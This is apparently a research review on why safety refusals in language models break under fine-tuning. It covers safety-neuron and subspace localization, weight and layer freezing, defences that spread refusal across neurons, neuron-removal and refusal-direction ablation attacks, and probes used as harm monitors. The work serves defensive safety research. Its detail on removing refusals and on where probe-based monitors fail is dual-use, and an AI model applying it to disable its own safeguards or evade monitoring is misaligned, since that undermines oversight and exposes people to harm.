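The last column requires measuring both how often the model refuses and how good its harmful answers are. The idea that small fine-tuning attacks only release abilities the model already has would be wrong if ten examples could make a model that had never learned the dangerous material give expert answers on matters those examples did not cover.

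### What makes a test fair

Researchers should measure separately how far a part of a model is necessary for a behaviour and how far it is sufficient. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) sets out both measures for dangerous knowledge, based on pairs of hazardous and harmless prompts that match in topic, length and format. The same approach would suit refusal. Let *s* be the log-odds that the model refuses. The two measures, averaged over many pairs, are

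necessity = *s*(harmful request) − *s*(harmful request, with the part's state copied from the harmless one),

sufficiency = *s*(harmless request, with the part's state copied from the harmful one) − *s*(harmless request).

Suppose *s* is 6 for a harmful request and −6 for its harmless partner. If copying a part's state from the harmless request to the harmful one lowers *s* from 6 to 5, the part's necessity is 1. If copying its state in the other direction raises *s* from −6 to 4, its sufficiency is 10. This part can produce a refusal almost by itself, but the model can refuse almost as strongly without it, presumably because other parts can also produce a refusal.

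The distinction also applies to the weights an attack changes. Freezing the located weights during fine-tuning tests whether an attack has to change them to remove the safety behaviour, and training only those weights tests whether changing them is enough.

Freezing weights also makes learning harder, and a model that has learned less from harmful examples will probably refuse more, whatever makes its safety behaviour fragile. Researchers should therefore compare models at the same training loss and check that the models have retained the same amount of skill. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which studies removing knowledge from models, controls for retained skill by comparing methods at the point where general performance has fallen to 95% of its original level. It also compares the whole curve of forgetting against retention, since a single point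 can favour one method.

Using identical settings does not solve this problem. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained pairs of models to correct the failures of AI agents, on the same data with the same settings. One model in each pair could change only the layers that an earlier analysis had picked out, and the other could change them all. For the Qwen model, this meant 3.3 million adjustable numbers against 15 million, so the two might not fit the data equally well. The researchers did fix six criteria before any run, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards.

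A test of whether more widely spread refusals last longer has to vary the model while keeping the data and the attack the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses this design to study the removal of knowledge. A test on refusals should also start with models that refuse equally often.

Any experiment on located weights needs a control that uses the same number of random weights. But removing random weights can damage the model's general ability. When Wei and colleagues deleted 10% of the weights at random, the model's average accuracy fell below 0.5, whereas accuracy stayed largely stable when they deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores. The control therefore also has to leave the model with as much skill as the experiment does.

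Weak controls can make a result look better than it is. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compares removing selected refusal features with pushing the model's whole internal state in one direction. Removing the features seemed to work better, but stronger controls overturned that result on Gemma-2-9B. One of these controls applied the push only at the layer where the features were removed, instead of at every layer.

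Researchers also need several runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a different kind of fine-tuning, the variation between such runs was about twice as large as the error that researchers usually report. A single fine-tuned model can also score differently each time it is tested if its answers are sampled randomly. Fraser and colleagues tested the same models five times, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. If a freeze lowers attack success by five points in only one run, the drop may therefore be due to chance.

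A judge model, rather than a search for refusal phrases, should mark the answers, because frozen or pruned models may write garbled text that a phrase search could count as compliance. Judges make mistakes too. The one Fraser and colleagues used had agreed with human markers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The same judge should mark every model in a comparison.

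### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Even a fair test can mislead researchers who assume that training must change a behaviour where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

The researchers located each fact using causal tracing. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the model's representation of the words "Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. The researchers then copied the internal states of a few layers from the original run into the noisy run and measured how far the probability recovered. The fact appears to be stored in the layers that restore the probability most.

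They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If the best place to edit a fact were where it is stored, edits should have worked best in the layers with the strongest tracing results. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative in layer 6, the usual place to edit, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

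This may partly be because ROME left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

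Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that editing one layer can override what the others contain. They think tracing is informative, but about a different question than editing is. Their experiments covered only simple facts in two models without safety training, so refusal may behave differently. Still, the original refusals may have depended on the located weights even if an attack succeeds while those weights are frozen.

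Changing a behaviour by editing chosen parts of a model is also weak evidence that the behaviour is located in those parts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads improved truthfulness far more than a simple edit to random heads. When they used training to find the best edit for each set, random heads often did just as well, and the results came close to those of fine-tuning the model without restricting it to chosen heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these worked as well, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

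To control where knowledge was stored, Lee and colleagues taught two models facts about invented authors while letting only a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output vectors change. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four methods and five seeds, changing the same vectors had no clear advantage, and every *p*-value was above 0.3.

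Other studies found that location does matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to different parts of a model, keeping the number of weights equal. Edits to the MLP layers that look up a fact held up better against reworded questions and retraining than edits elsewhere. Choosing layers by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than changing the whole model.

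In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in known weights. Existing removal methods hardly targeted those weights. The most precise scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method restricted to the correct weights removed email addresses well, and fewer of them resurfaced after further training. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the best existing method was equally good at preventing this. The main comparison also doesn't test the simple method on random weights, so part of its advantage may come from the method rather than the choice of weights.

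These results are compatible if changing an answer and making the change last are different problems. Lee and colleagues measured how well models forgot some facts and kept others, while the two studies that favour precise location also tested whether the forgotten facts came back. If refusals behave the same way, an attack could remove them by changing weights in many different places, but a developer who wants them to survive further training would have to consider where in the model they are.

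## Are the safety weights separate, and does protecting them help?

Tests have cast doubt on two assumptions behind locking a model's safety weights while letting customers train the rest. The first is that refusals depend on weights that the model's other abilities don't use. The second is that training can't remove refusals without changing the locked weights.

### Searching for a safety subspace

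Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a region of the weights devoted to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted the weights of each pretrained model from those of its aligned version to get the change made by alignment. For each weight matrix, they then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this change by size. The candidate "safety subspace" is the span of the *k* largest directions. If these directions are the columns of *U*ₖ, the projection onto the subspace is *P* = *U*ₖ*U*ₖᵀ.

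Next they trained each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems in one run and on 4,000 harmful answers in another. Let Δ*W* be the change that one of these runs made to a matrix *W*. They built two kinds of model that received only part of it:

- parallel: *W* + *P*Δ*W*
- orthogonal: *W* + (*I* − *P*)Δ*W*

Suppose a layer has two outputs and alignment changed only the first. If one column of Δ*W* is (3, 4), the parallel model receives (3, 0) and the orthogonal model receives (0, 4).

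If the top directions were specific to safety, a parallel model should keep most of the harm from harmful training but little of the skill from maths training. The table shows the results for models that kept half of the directions, either the largest half or a random half from the same decomposition. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy: aligned | Random half | Top half | Full training | Harmfulness: aligned | Random half | Top half | Full training |
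|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 2.09 | 2.61 | 3.41 |

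The top half beat the random half on both measures in every model, although both halves kept about the same share of the update's squared length. Fine-tuning had therefore not moved the weights further along the top directions than along others, but a movement of a given length had more effect along the top directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions serve general learning and strengthen whatever the new data teach.

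They also describe the effect on useful and harmful learning as equal, which slightly overstates the results. In Llama 2, the top half kept 60% of the gain in maths, compared with 50% for the random half. It kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for the random half. The advantage of the top half was larger for harm than for maths in four of the five models. These shares are rough, because the maths scores are rounded to the nearest 0.01 and the whole gain is sometimes only 0.07. Still, some directions may matter somewhat more for safety than for skill.

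For the orthogonal test, the researchers trained the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, then tried to filter out the harm. They report that removing the top directions lowered maths accuracy faster than removing random ones, and lowered harmfulness at about the same rate. This finding depends on the paper's graphs. The tables have captions that describe the parallel test, and their scores rise with the number of directions, as they would in models that keep those directions.

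Earlier defences assumed that a separate safety subspace exists. SafeLoRA projects a fine-tuning update onto the direction of alignment when the two differ too much, while SaLoRA restricts updates to directions at right angles to existing safety features. Because these restrictions are so different, they seem more likely to preserve refusals mainly by making the update smaller than by isolating the same safety region. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that constraints of this kind limit both good and bad changes in behaviour.

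The difference between an aligned model and its pretrained version includes everything the developer taught it after pretraining. The aligned Qwen 1.5B model solved 47% of the maths problems, compared with 21% for the pretrained one, so it makes sense that the largest changes serve general skill. The researchers therefore trained the pretrained Llama models only on answers labelled safe. They found the same pattern, but these models never became very safe. In Llama 2, this training lowered the harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own chat model scored 1.74. Harmful training then raised the score to only 3.84, so there was little change for any subspace to account for.

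### Measuring overlap

The top directions of alignment might just be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compared the changes from maths training, harmful training and alignment directly. For each change, they took the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of its squared length. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ hold the *k*₁ and *k*₂ directions for two changes, the overlap is

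‖*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂),

where the double bars mean adding up the squares of all the entries and taking the root. The overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random sets in a space of *d* dimensions have an expected overlap of max(*k*₁, *k*₂)/*d*. In ordinary three-dimensional space, for example, the horizontal plane and a line in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.36. That is less than chance, since a random line and plane average 0.67.

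All the pairs overlapped more than would be expected by chance. If there were a region for safety, alignment and harmful training should both change it, in opposite ways, and so overlap most with each other. In the aligned models, however, the largest overlap was between maths training and harmful training. This may be partly because these two runs started from the same weights and used the same settings, while the developer had done the alignment separately and on a much larger scale. That does not explain why, in the models trained only on safe answers, maths training overlapped more with the safety training than harmful training did, since both started from the same safety-trained model.

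The researchers found similar overlap in the models' internal states. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with maths prompts. However, two groups can occupy the same subspace and still be separable. Suppose every harmful prompt has the state (1, *x*) and every harmless one (−1, *x*), where *x* varies widely. Both groups span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the first number separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but deny that such directions form a stable region that is specific to safety and survives further training.

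### Whether this contradicts the sparse account

Wei and colleagues reached their sparse set only by excluding the weights with high utility scores, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues exclude nothing. If alignment moves the weights by 10 along a direction that also supports general skill, and by 1 along a direction used only for refusal, the second movement makes up about 1% of the total squared length. A ranking by size therefore puts the shared direction first.

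The two studies also look for different things, one for output directions and the other for individual links. The projection *P* acts on the outputs of a matrix and treats all its columns alike. In the earlier toy matrix, the two isolated entries were in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1. No projection of outputs can keep just these two entries and discard their neighbours. The safety-critical links are scattered through every row of every matrix, so a search over output directions could easily miss them.

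Both sets of findings can therefore be true. There is probably no compact block of directions reserved for safety, which would make it harder for defences to work by filtering updates. But a scattered set of weights may still matter more for refusal than for anything else. To test this, one could remove the main directions of the maths update from the candidate subspace, as Wei and colleagues do for rank components, and see whether what remains still affects harmfulness more than maths.

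### When safety neurons also do maths

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found more evidence that safety and skill are entangled in *When Thinking Backfires*, a study of why training on reasoning can weaken refusals. They reworded harmful requests to make the model more certain to refuse, and picked the MLP neurons whose activity rose most in response to the rewording. Switching these neurons off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.26% on average, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. It also reduced maths accuracy by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for the random neurons.

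The neurons clearly do more than refuse, but the researchers did not try to exclude those that matter for skill, so the result resembles what Wei and colleagues found when they skipped that step. Choosing neurons by a large rise in activity may also favour those that are very active in general, and a random set would not match that level of activity.

Yan and colleagues then asked whether learning maths uses up the resources that safety needs. After maths training, they measured how far the neurons' activity had fallen on harmful requests, δ(safe), and how far it had risen on maths problems, δ(maths). They combined the two into

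2 δ(safe) δ(maths) / ( δ(safe) + δ(maths) ),

which is high only when both are high. Shifts of 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.4, while shifts of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.18. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the score for the safety neurons had a correlation of 0.89 with the rise in harmful answers. The average across four models was 0.65, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. However, it was only 0.30 in one of the models, and in another the random neurons did almost as well (0.68 against 0.71). Successive checkpoints from a training run are also not independent, because two quantities that both grow during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

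*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025), the published version of the study that patched safety neurons into models without safety training, suggests that shared neurons also explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

### Freezing the weights

A developer could freeze the weights that matter most for safety, even if those weights also serve other purposes, and accept some loss of flexibility. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model then answered.

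| Training examples | No weights frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With 100 training examples, freezing two thirds of the model lowered attack success from 0.94 to 0.89. Each figure comes from 100 test requests, so the difference is only five requests and could easily be chance. Freezing clearly helped only against training on ten examples, and even then, preventing more than half of the successful attacks required freezing a large part of the model.

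The percentages in the table (10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%) are shares of the weights in the matrices that the search covers, which hold about 96% of the model's weights. The researchers therefore froze all the weights with high safety scores, including those that also matter for skill. The most successful removals in the same paper drew on roughly the top 5% of safety scores. Even the smallest freeze should therefore have covered nearly all the safety-critical weights, but it made no difference.

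The paper reports that the training examples came from Alpaca, a harmless dataset, but its results leave some doubt about this. He and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of only 13.0% after training the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples. The paper's rate of 0.53 with ten examples is much closer to the 50.0% that Qi and colleagues reported for ten harmful ones. Either the training settings were unusually harsh or the examples were not ordinary Alpaca data. This matters because training on harmless data should move the isolated weights very little, so freezing them would change little whatever their role in refusal.

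Wei and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. These pathways can be simple, because a frozen weight's effect still depends on its input, which earlier layers can change. If a harmful request gives a frozen weight of 2 an input of 3, the weight adds 6 toward refusal. If training changes an earlier layer so that the input falls to 0.5, the same weight adds only 1. Training could also leave the 6 in place and change a later layer so that the 6 no longer affects the output.

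The search may instead have located the wrong weights. Li, Su and colleagues found that searches using different safety data identify sets of weights that only partly overlap. This could explain why freezing a small share of the weights fails, but it is a poor explanation when two thirds of the model is frozen, unless the safety score is close to meaningless, which the removal experiments suggest it is not.

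A third possibility is that refusal relies on so much of the model's general machinery that freezing weights cannot protect all of it. The overlap between safety and skill makes this plausible, but another result in the same paper counts against it. When the researchers deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores, the models kept refusing. The 13B model still resisted almost all adversarial suffixes with up to about 45% of its weights deleted. The weights left trainable in the largest freeze also had low safety scores, and they made up about a third of the 7B model. The original refusals probably did not need these weights, yet training them was enough to remove those refusals. This is better explained by fine-tuning bypassing the original mechanism than by fine-tuning damaging it.

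The experiment lacks a control that freezes the same number of randomly chosen weights. If that also lowered attack success from 0.53 to about 0.23, the improvement would come from slower learning, not from protecting the safety weights. Other researchers have reproduced the main result. In a study of multilingual models cited by Ponkshe and colleagues, freezing the parameters that affected alignment also failed to keep the models safe.

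Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, find safety neurons that make up less than 1% of all parameters. They report that separating these from the "foundation neurons" behind general ability makes safety more robust to later fine-tuning. If so, developers can train a model to keep safety and general ability at least partly separate. But they tested this by fine-tuning on ordinary downstream tasks, which weaken refusals less than harmful examples do. The safety neurons are also mostly in attention layers, where Wei and colleagues found safety and utility hardest to tell apart.

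### Freezing whole layers

A scattered freeze leaves some trainable weights in every layer, so training can change the computation at any depth. Freezing whole layers prevents this in part of the network. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared how the internal states for malicious and normal queries change from layer to layer. They identified a small group of adjacent layers in the middle of the model that are crucial for telling the two apart. They located the group's boundaries by rescaling the weights of different layers and observing how this changed the model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. They report that freezing these "safety layers" during fine-tuning kept the model much safer than full fine-tuning did, and that it learned its new task about as well.

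This is a better result than Wei and colleagues obtained, and the training data may be part of the reason. The first version of *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) describes the threat as normal data and backdoor data that contain nothing malicious. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that training on harmful examples can get around a layer freeze by changing the layers above the frozen ones. Freezing the middle layers can preserve the model's ability to recognise a harmful request, but it cannot ensure that the later layers still produce a refusal. Training on harmful answers directly pushes those later layers away from refusing, while training on harmless data does so much less.

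Layer freezing may therefore help a company adapt a model without accidentally weakening its safety behaviour. It does not protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can unfreeze any layer.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

If refusal is fragile because it depends on few weights, developers could make it depend on more. Wei and colleagues suggested making the safety-critical parts harder to isolate, and several groups tried this in 2026. Their methods all prevent a model from relying on its existing safety neurons while it relearns to refuse, so it has to use other neurons.

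Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNeuron*, identify the safety neurons and freeze them during a further round of preference training. The frozen neurons stay active, but any improvement has to come from the rest of the network. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, go further and switch the neurons off while training the model to refuse. To keep the model from refusing everything, they also train it, with the neurons on, to match the original model's answers to harmless requests.

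Xie and colleagues call their version distributed safety alignment. They switch off the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal and randomly silence 15% of the others at each step, so that refusal cannot settle on a new small group. For a neuron with activity *a* and a refusal loss *L*, the contribution is

max( 0, −*a* × ∂*L*/∂*a* ),

averaged over many refusals. If *a* is 2 and the gradient is −0.3, switching the neuron off should raise the loss by about 0.6, so it scores 0.6. With a gradient of +0.3, switching it off should make refusal easier, so it scores zero. The safety score for single weights ignores this difference in sign.

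All three methods have been tested against the same attack, which searches the finished model again for safety neurons and removes them. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests two Qwen models answered after the attack.

| Training before the attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Type of attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original alignment | 279 | 270 | Removal |
| Ordinary preference training for safety | 245 | 255 | Removal |
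| SafeNeuron | 183 | 56 | Removal |
| Mask2Shield | 35 | 44 | Removal only; the paper excludes retraining |
| Distributed safety alignment | 9 | 18 | Removal and blocking the refusal direction; no fine-tuning in the main tests |

Refusal can evidently survive the loss of the neurons that seem most important for it. Ying and colleagues include a good control, in which they switch off a random set of neurons instead of the located ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 2 requests succeeded after training with the located neurons off, compared with 209 with the random set off and 220 with none off. The search therefore finds something that matters for this attack. The results from Xie and colleagues are less clear. On the 7B model, their full method reduced successes from 279 to 9, but plain safety training on their data and versions with only one of the two kinds of silencing reduced them to between 21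 and 38. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the full method.

After Mask2Shield is applied, removing neurons tends to break the model before it breaks refusal. When Ying and colleagues deleted the top 5% of safety neurons from a defended Llama model, it answered only 18 harmful requests, but about a third of its outputs were no longer valid text. When they deleted 10%, none of the outputs were valid. The entanglement of safety with general skills makes filters and freezes less effective, but here it helps the defender, because attackers who remove the neurons behind refusal also destroy the skills that make the model useful to them.

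Fine-tuning does not involve the same trade-off. Its examples reward fluent, useful answers, so training preserves or repairs skills while removing refusals. None of the published results for these three methods measure how long refusals last under fine-tuning. Ying and colleagues state that their results do not show robustness to retraining. Their defence is a small round of fine-tuning, with 600 pairs of examples and usually less than an hour on one GPU, so another small round might undo it.

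Spreading refusal over many neurons could even make it easier to train away. Suppose refusal depends entirely on one neuron with an activity of 1 and an output weight of 6. Removing that neuron ends refusal, and training has to change its weight by 6 to cancel its contribution. Now suppose refusal depends instead on 100 neurons, each with an activity of 1 and an output weight of 0.06. Removing one of them reduces the total contribution by only 1%. But training can cancel the total by changing each weight by 0.06, a combined movement of length 0.6, which is a tenth of the distance needed for the single neuron. The gradient changes all the weights together because they all contribute in the same direction. In the curvature view, spreading refusal out has raised the peak sensitivity instead of lowering it. Redundancy would help against training only if the neurons supported refusal in separate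 ways, so that no single movement could cancel them all.

Xie and colleagues tested their defended models by blocking the refusal direction in the residual stream, which disables every neuron that writes to it, however many there are. On Qwen2.5-7B, this attack succeeded on 289 of 313 requests, compared with 299 on the original model, so the new neurons apparently write to the same direction as the old ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, the number fell from 133 to 17, so in that model the training seems to have created refusals that do not depend on the original direction. Fine-tuning these two defended models on the same harmful examples would directly test whether that kind of redundancy makes refusals last longer.

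## Does fine-tuning erase the recognition of harm or disconnect it from refusal?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then act on that. Fine-tuning could damage either step. A model that could no longer distinguish robbing a bank from opening a bank account would help with both, and so would a model that could still distinguish them but had stopped refusing. Their refusal rates would be the same, so researchers have to examine the models' internal states to find out which step failed.

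The small-change and first-words views imply that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning. If it does, a model could be repaired by reconnecting that recognition to refusal, which may take much less training than teaching the model again to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two different tokens

The software around a chat model adds a template to each request, a few tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The model has processed the whole request by the last token of the request, but it computes the first word of its answer at the last token of the template.

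Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared internal states at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Harmful requests that the model accepted had states similar to those of refused harmful requests at the first position, but similar to those of accepted harmless requests at the second. So the first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

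Zhao and colleagues obtained a "harmfulness direction" by taking the average state at the last token of harmful requests and subtracting the same average for harmless ones. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. In an example about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". In an example about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question, while the harmfulness direction seems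 to affect the model's assessment of harm. A later paper, *HARC* (2026), also reports separable directions and describes training models to couple them.

### Frozen probes on 138 fine-tuned models

Cao, Lyu and colleagues, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), ran the largest test of whether fine-tuning on harmless data erases the recognition of harm. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They made another 18 by fine-tuning all the weights of two of the original models.

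The researchers counted a model's refusals as weakened if its harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests it answered, rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 models, nearly all of them trained on instruction-style data (Alpaca, Dolly or programming instructions). Training on maths problems or medical exam questions did little to weaken refusals, except in OLMo, where the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

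Before this training, Cao and colleagues fitted probes to the aligned models, one for each layer at each of the two positions. A probe gives an internal state *h* the score *w* · *h* + *b*, with *w* and *b* chosen so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. They then applied these probes to the fine-tuned models without refitting them.

A newly fitted probe would show only that the information exists somewhere in the state, perhaps in a form that the rest of the model does not respond to. A frozen probe shows whether the information still has its original form. To measure this, Cao and colleagues used the separation between the two groups of scores,

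*d*′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / *s*,

where *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group. Retention is *d*′ in the fine-tuned model divided by *d*′ in the aligned one.

Suppose the aligned model's average scores are 8 for harmful requests and −8 for harmless ones, with a spread of 2, so that *d*′ is 8. After fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 0.5, the harmless average stays at −8 and the spread grows to 2.6. This lowers *d*′ to about 3.3, so retention is 0.41. With a cutoff of zero, the probe now misses almost half of the harmful requests, although nearly all harmful requests still score higher than nearly all harmless ones.

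These proportions are close to what Cao and colleagues found at the template's last token in models whose refusals weakened. The gap between the averages shrank to a median of 53% of its original size, and the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. At the request's last token, the gap stayed between 97% and 113% of its original size in all 138 models. Even a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests kept the full gap there.

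The table gives the median retention for the frozen probes and for several checks.

| Probe or test requests | Request's last token, refusals weakened | Request's last token, refusals kept | Template's last token, refusals weakened | Template's last token, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe fitted to each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
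| Matched safe and unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other collections | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the template's last token, the new probes recovered part of what the frozen probes had lost. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the form of some of the information there and weakened the rest.

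Retention at the template's last token was lower when compliance rose more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). At the request's last token, the correlation was only 0.16. However, a given level of retention does not correspond to the same change in compliance in every model. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation while its refusals weakened, but some Gemma models kept only 0.42 to 0.50 and their compliance rose by 8 points or less.

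The pattern also appears within a single model. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered typically scored 0.39 at the template's last token, while those it still refused scored 0.62. The aligned model's scores barely predicted which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, so the answered requests were not simply borderline cases before fine-tuning.

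The internal change came earlier than most of the rise in compliance. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. We would expect such a lag in models that, like these, always write their most probable token.

### What a surviving probe can show

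A probe shows what information a state contains, but the model may not use it. Whether a request was long could be read from the same states, and length presumably has little effect on whether the model refuses. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

The length probe also lost separation at the template's last token, even in models that kept their refusals, so part of the change there is a general effect of training on new answers. But the harmfulness probe lost much more separation than the length probe where refusals weakened, and less where they did not. We would also expect this position to be linked to refusal, because the first word of the answer comes directly from it. The result at the request's last token, where the separation survived, is better evidence of whether the model has forgotten what is harmful.

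Even that result is only partly surprising. Lee and colleagues fitted similar probes to pretrained models without alignment training. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.907 to 0.944 in these models and 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned versions. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84. Much of what a probe detects is therefore vocabulary and subject matter. Models learn these in pretraining, and a short round of benign fine-tuning is unlikely to remove them.

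Measurements of harm taken at the end of the request can also reflect which token comes last. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of the instruction's last token explained, in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, how strongly prompts registered on the harm direction. In Cao and colleagues' main test, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. If requests in one collection end with a question mark more often than those in the other, a probe could separate them without detecting harm.

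The XSTest prompts are the best check on this because each unsafe prompt has a similar safe one. On these prompts, retention at the request's last token was 0.96 when refusals had weakened, so the main result holds, but the contrast with the template's last token was much smaller (0.96 against 0.80). On requests from other collections, however, the separation at the request fell to 0.84.

A monitor for harmful requests that is calibrated on the aligned model would miss many of them, even if benign fine-tuning doesn't break it. Cao and colleagues write that such a monitor keeps working at the request's last token after benign fine-tuning. But even before fine-tuning, their probe at this position flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new collections.

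### The claim that fine-tuning breaks an output route

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the weights. It argues that pretraining gives a model its representations of harmful content, that alignment adds a route from those representations to a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts the end of that route, in the last layers.

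The table shows the effect of fine-tuning each model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and versions of them that had already received 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples.

| Model | Attack success before | After changing all weights | After LoRA | MMLU before | After changing all weights | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 68.2 |
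| Llama, 256 extra examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1 | 47.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, 256 extra examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7 | 68.7 | 73.8 |

The loss of general ability was mild for Qwen, as Guo and colleagues describe it, but not for Llama. Fine-tuning lowered the original Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0. Guessing scores 25 because each question has four options, so the model lost almost a third of its margin above chance. Accuracy on science questions, measured in a version of Llama trained for them, also fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. The fine-tuning therefore changed more in Llama than the connection between recognising harm and refusing.

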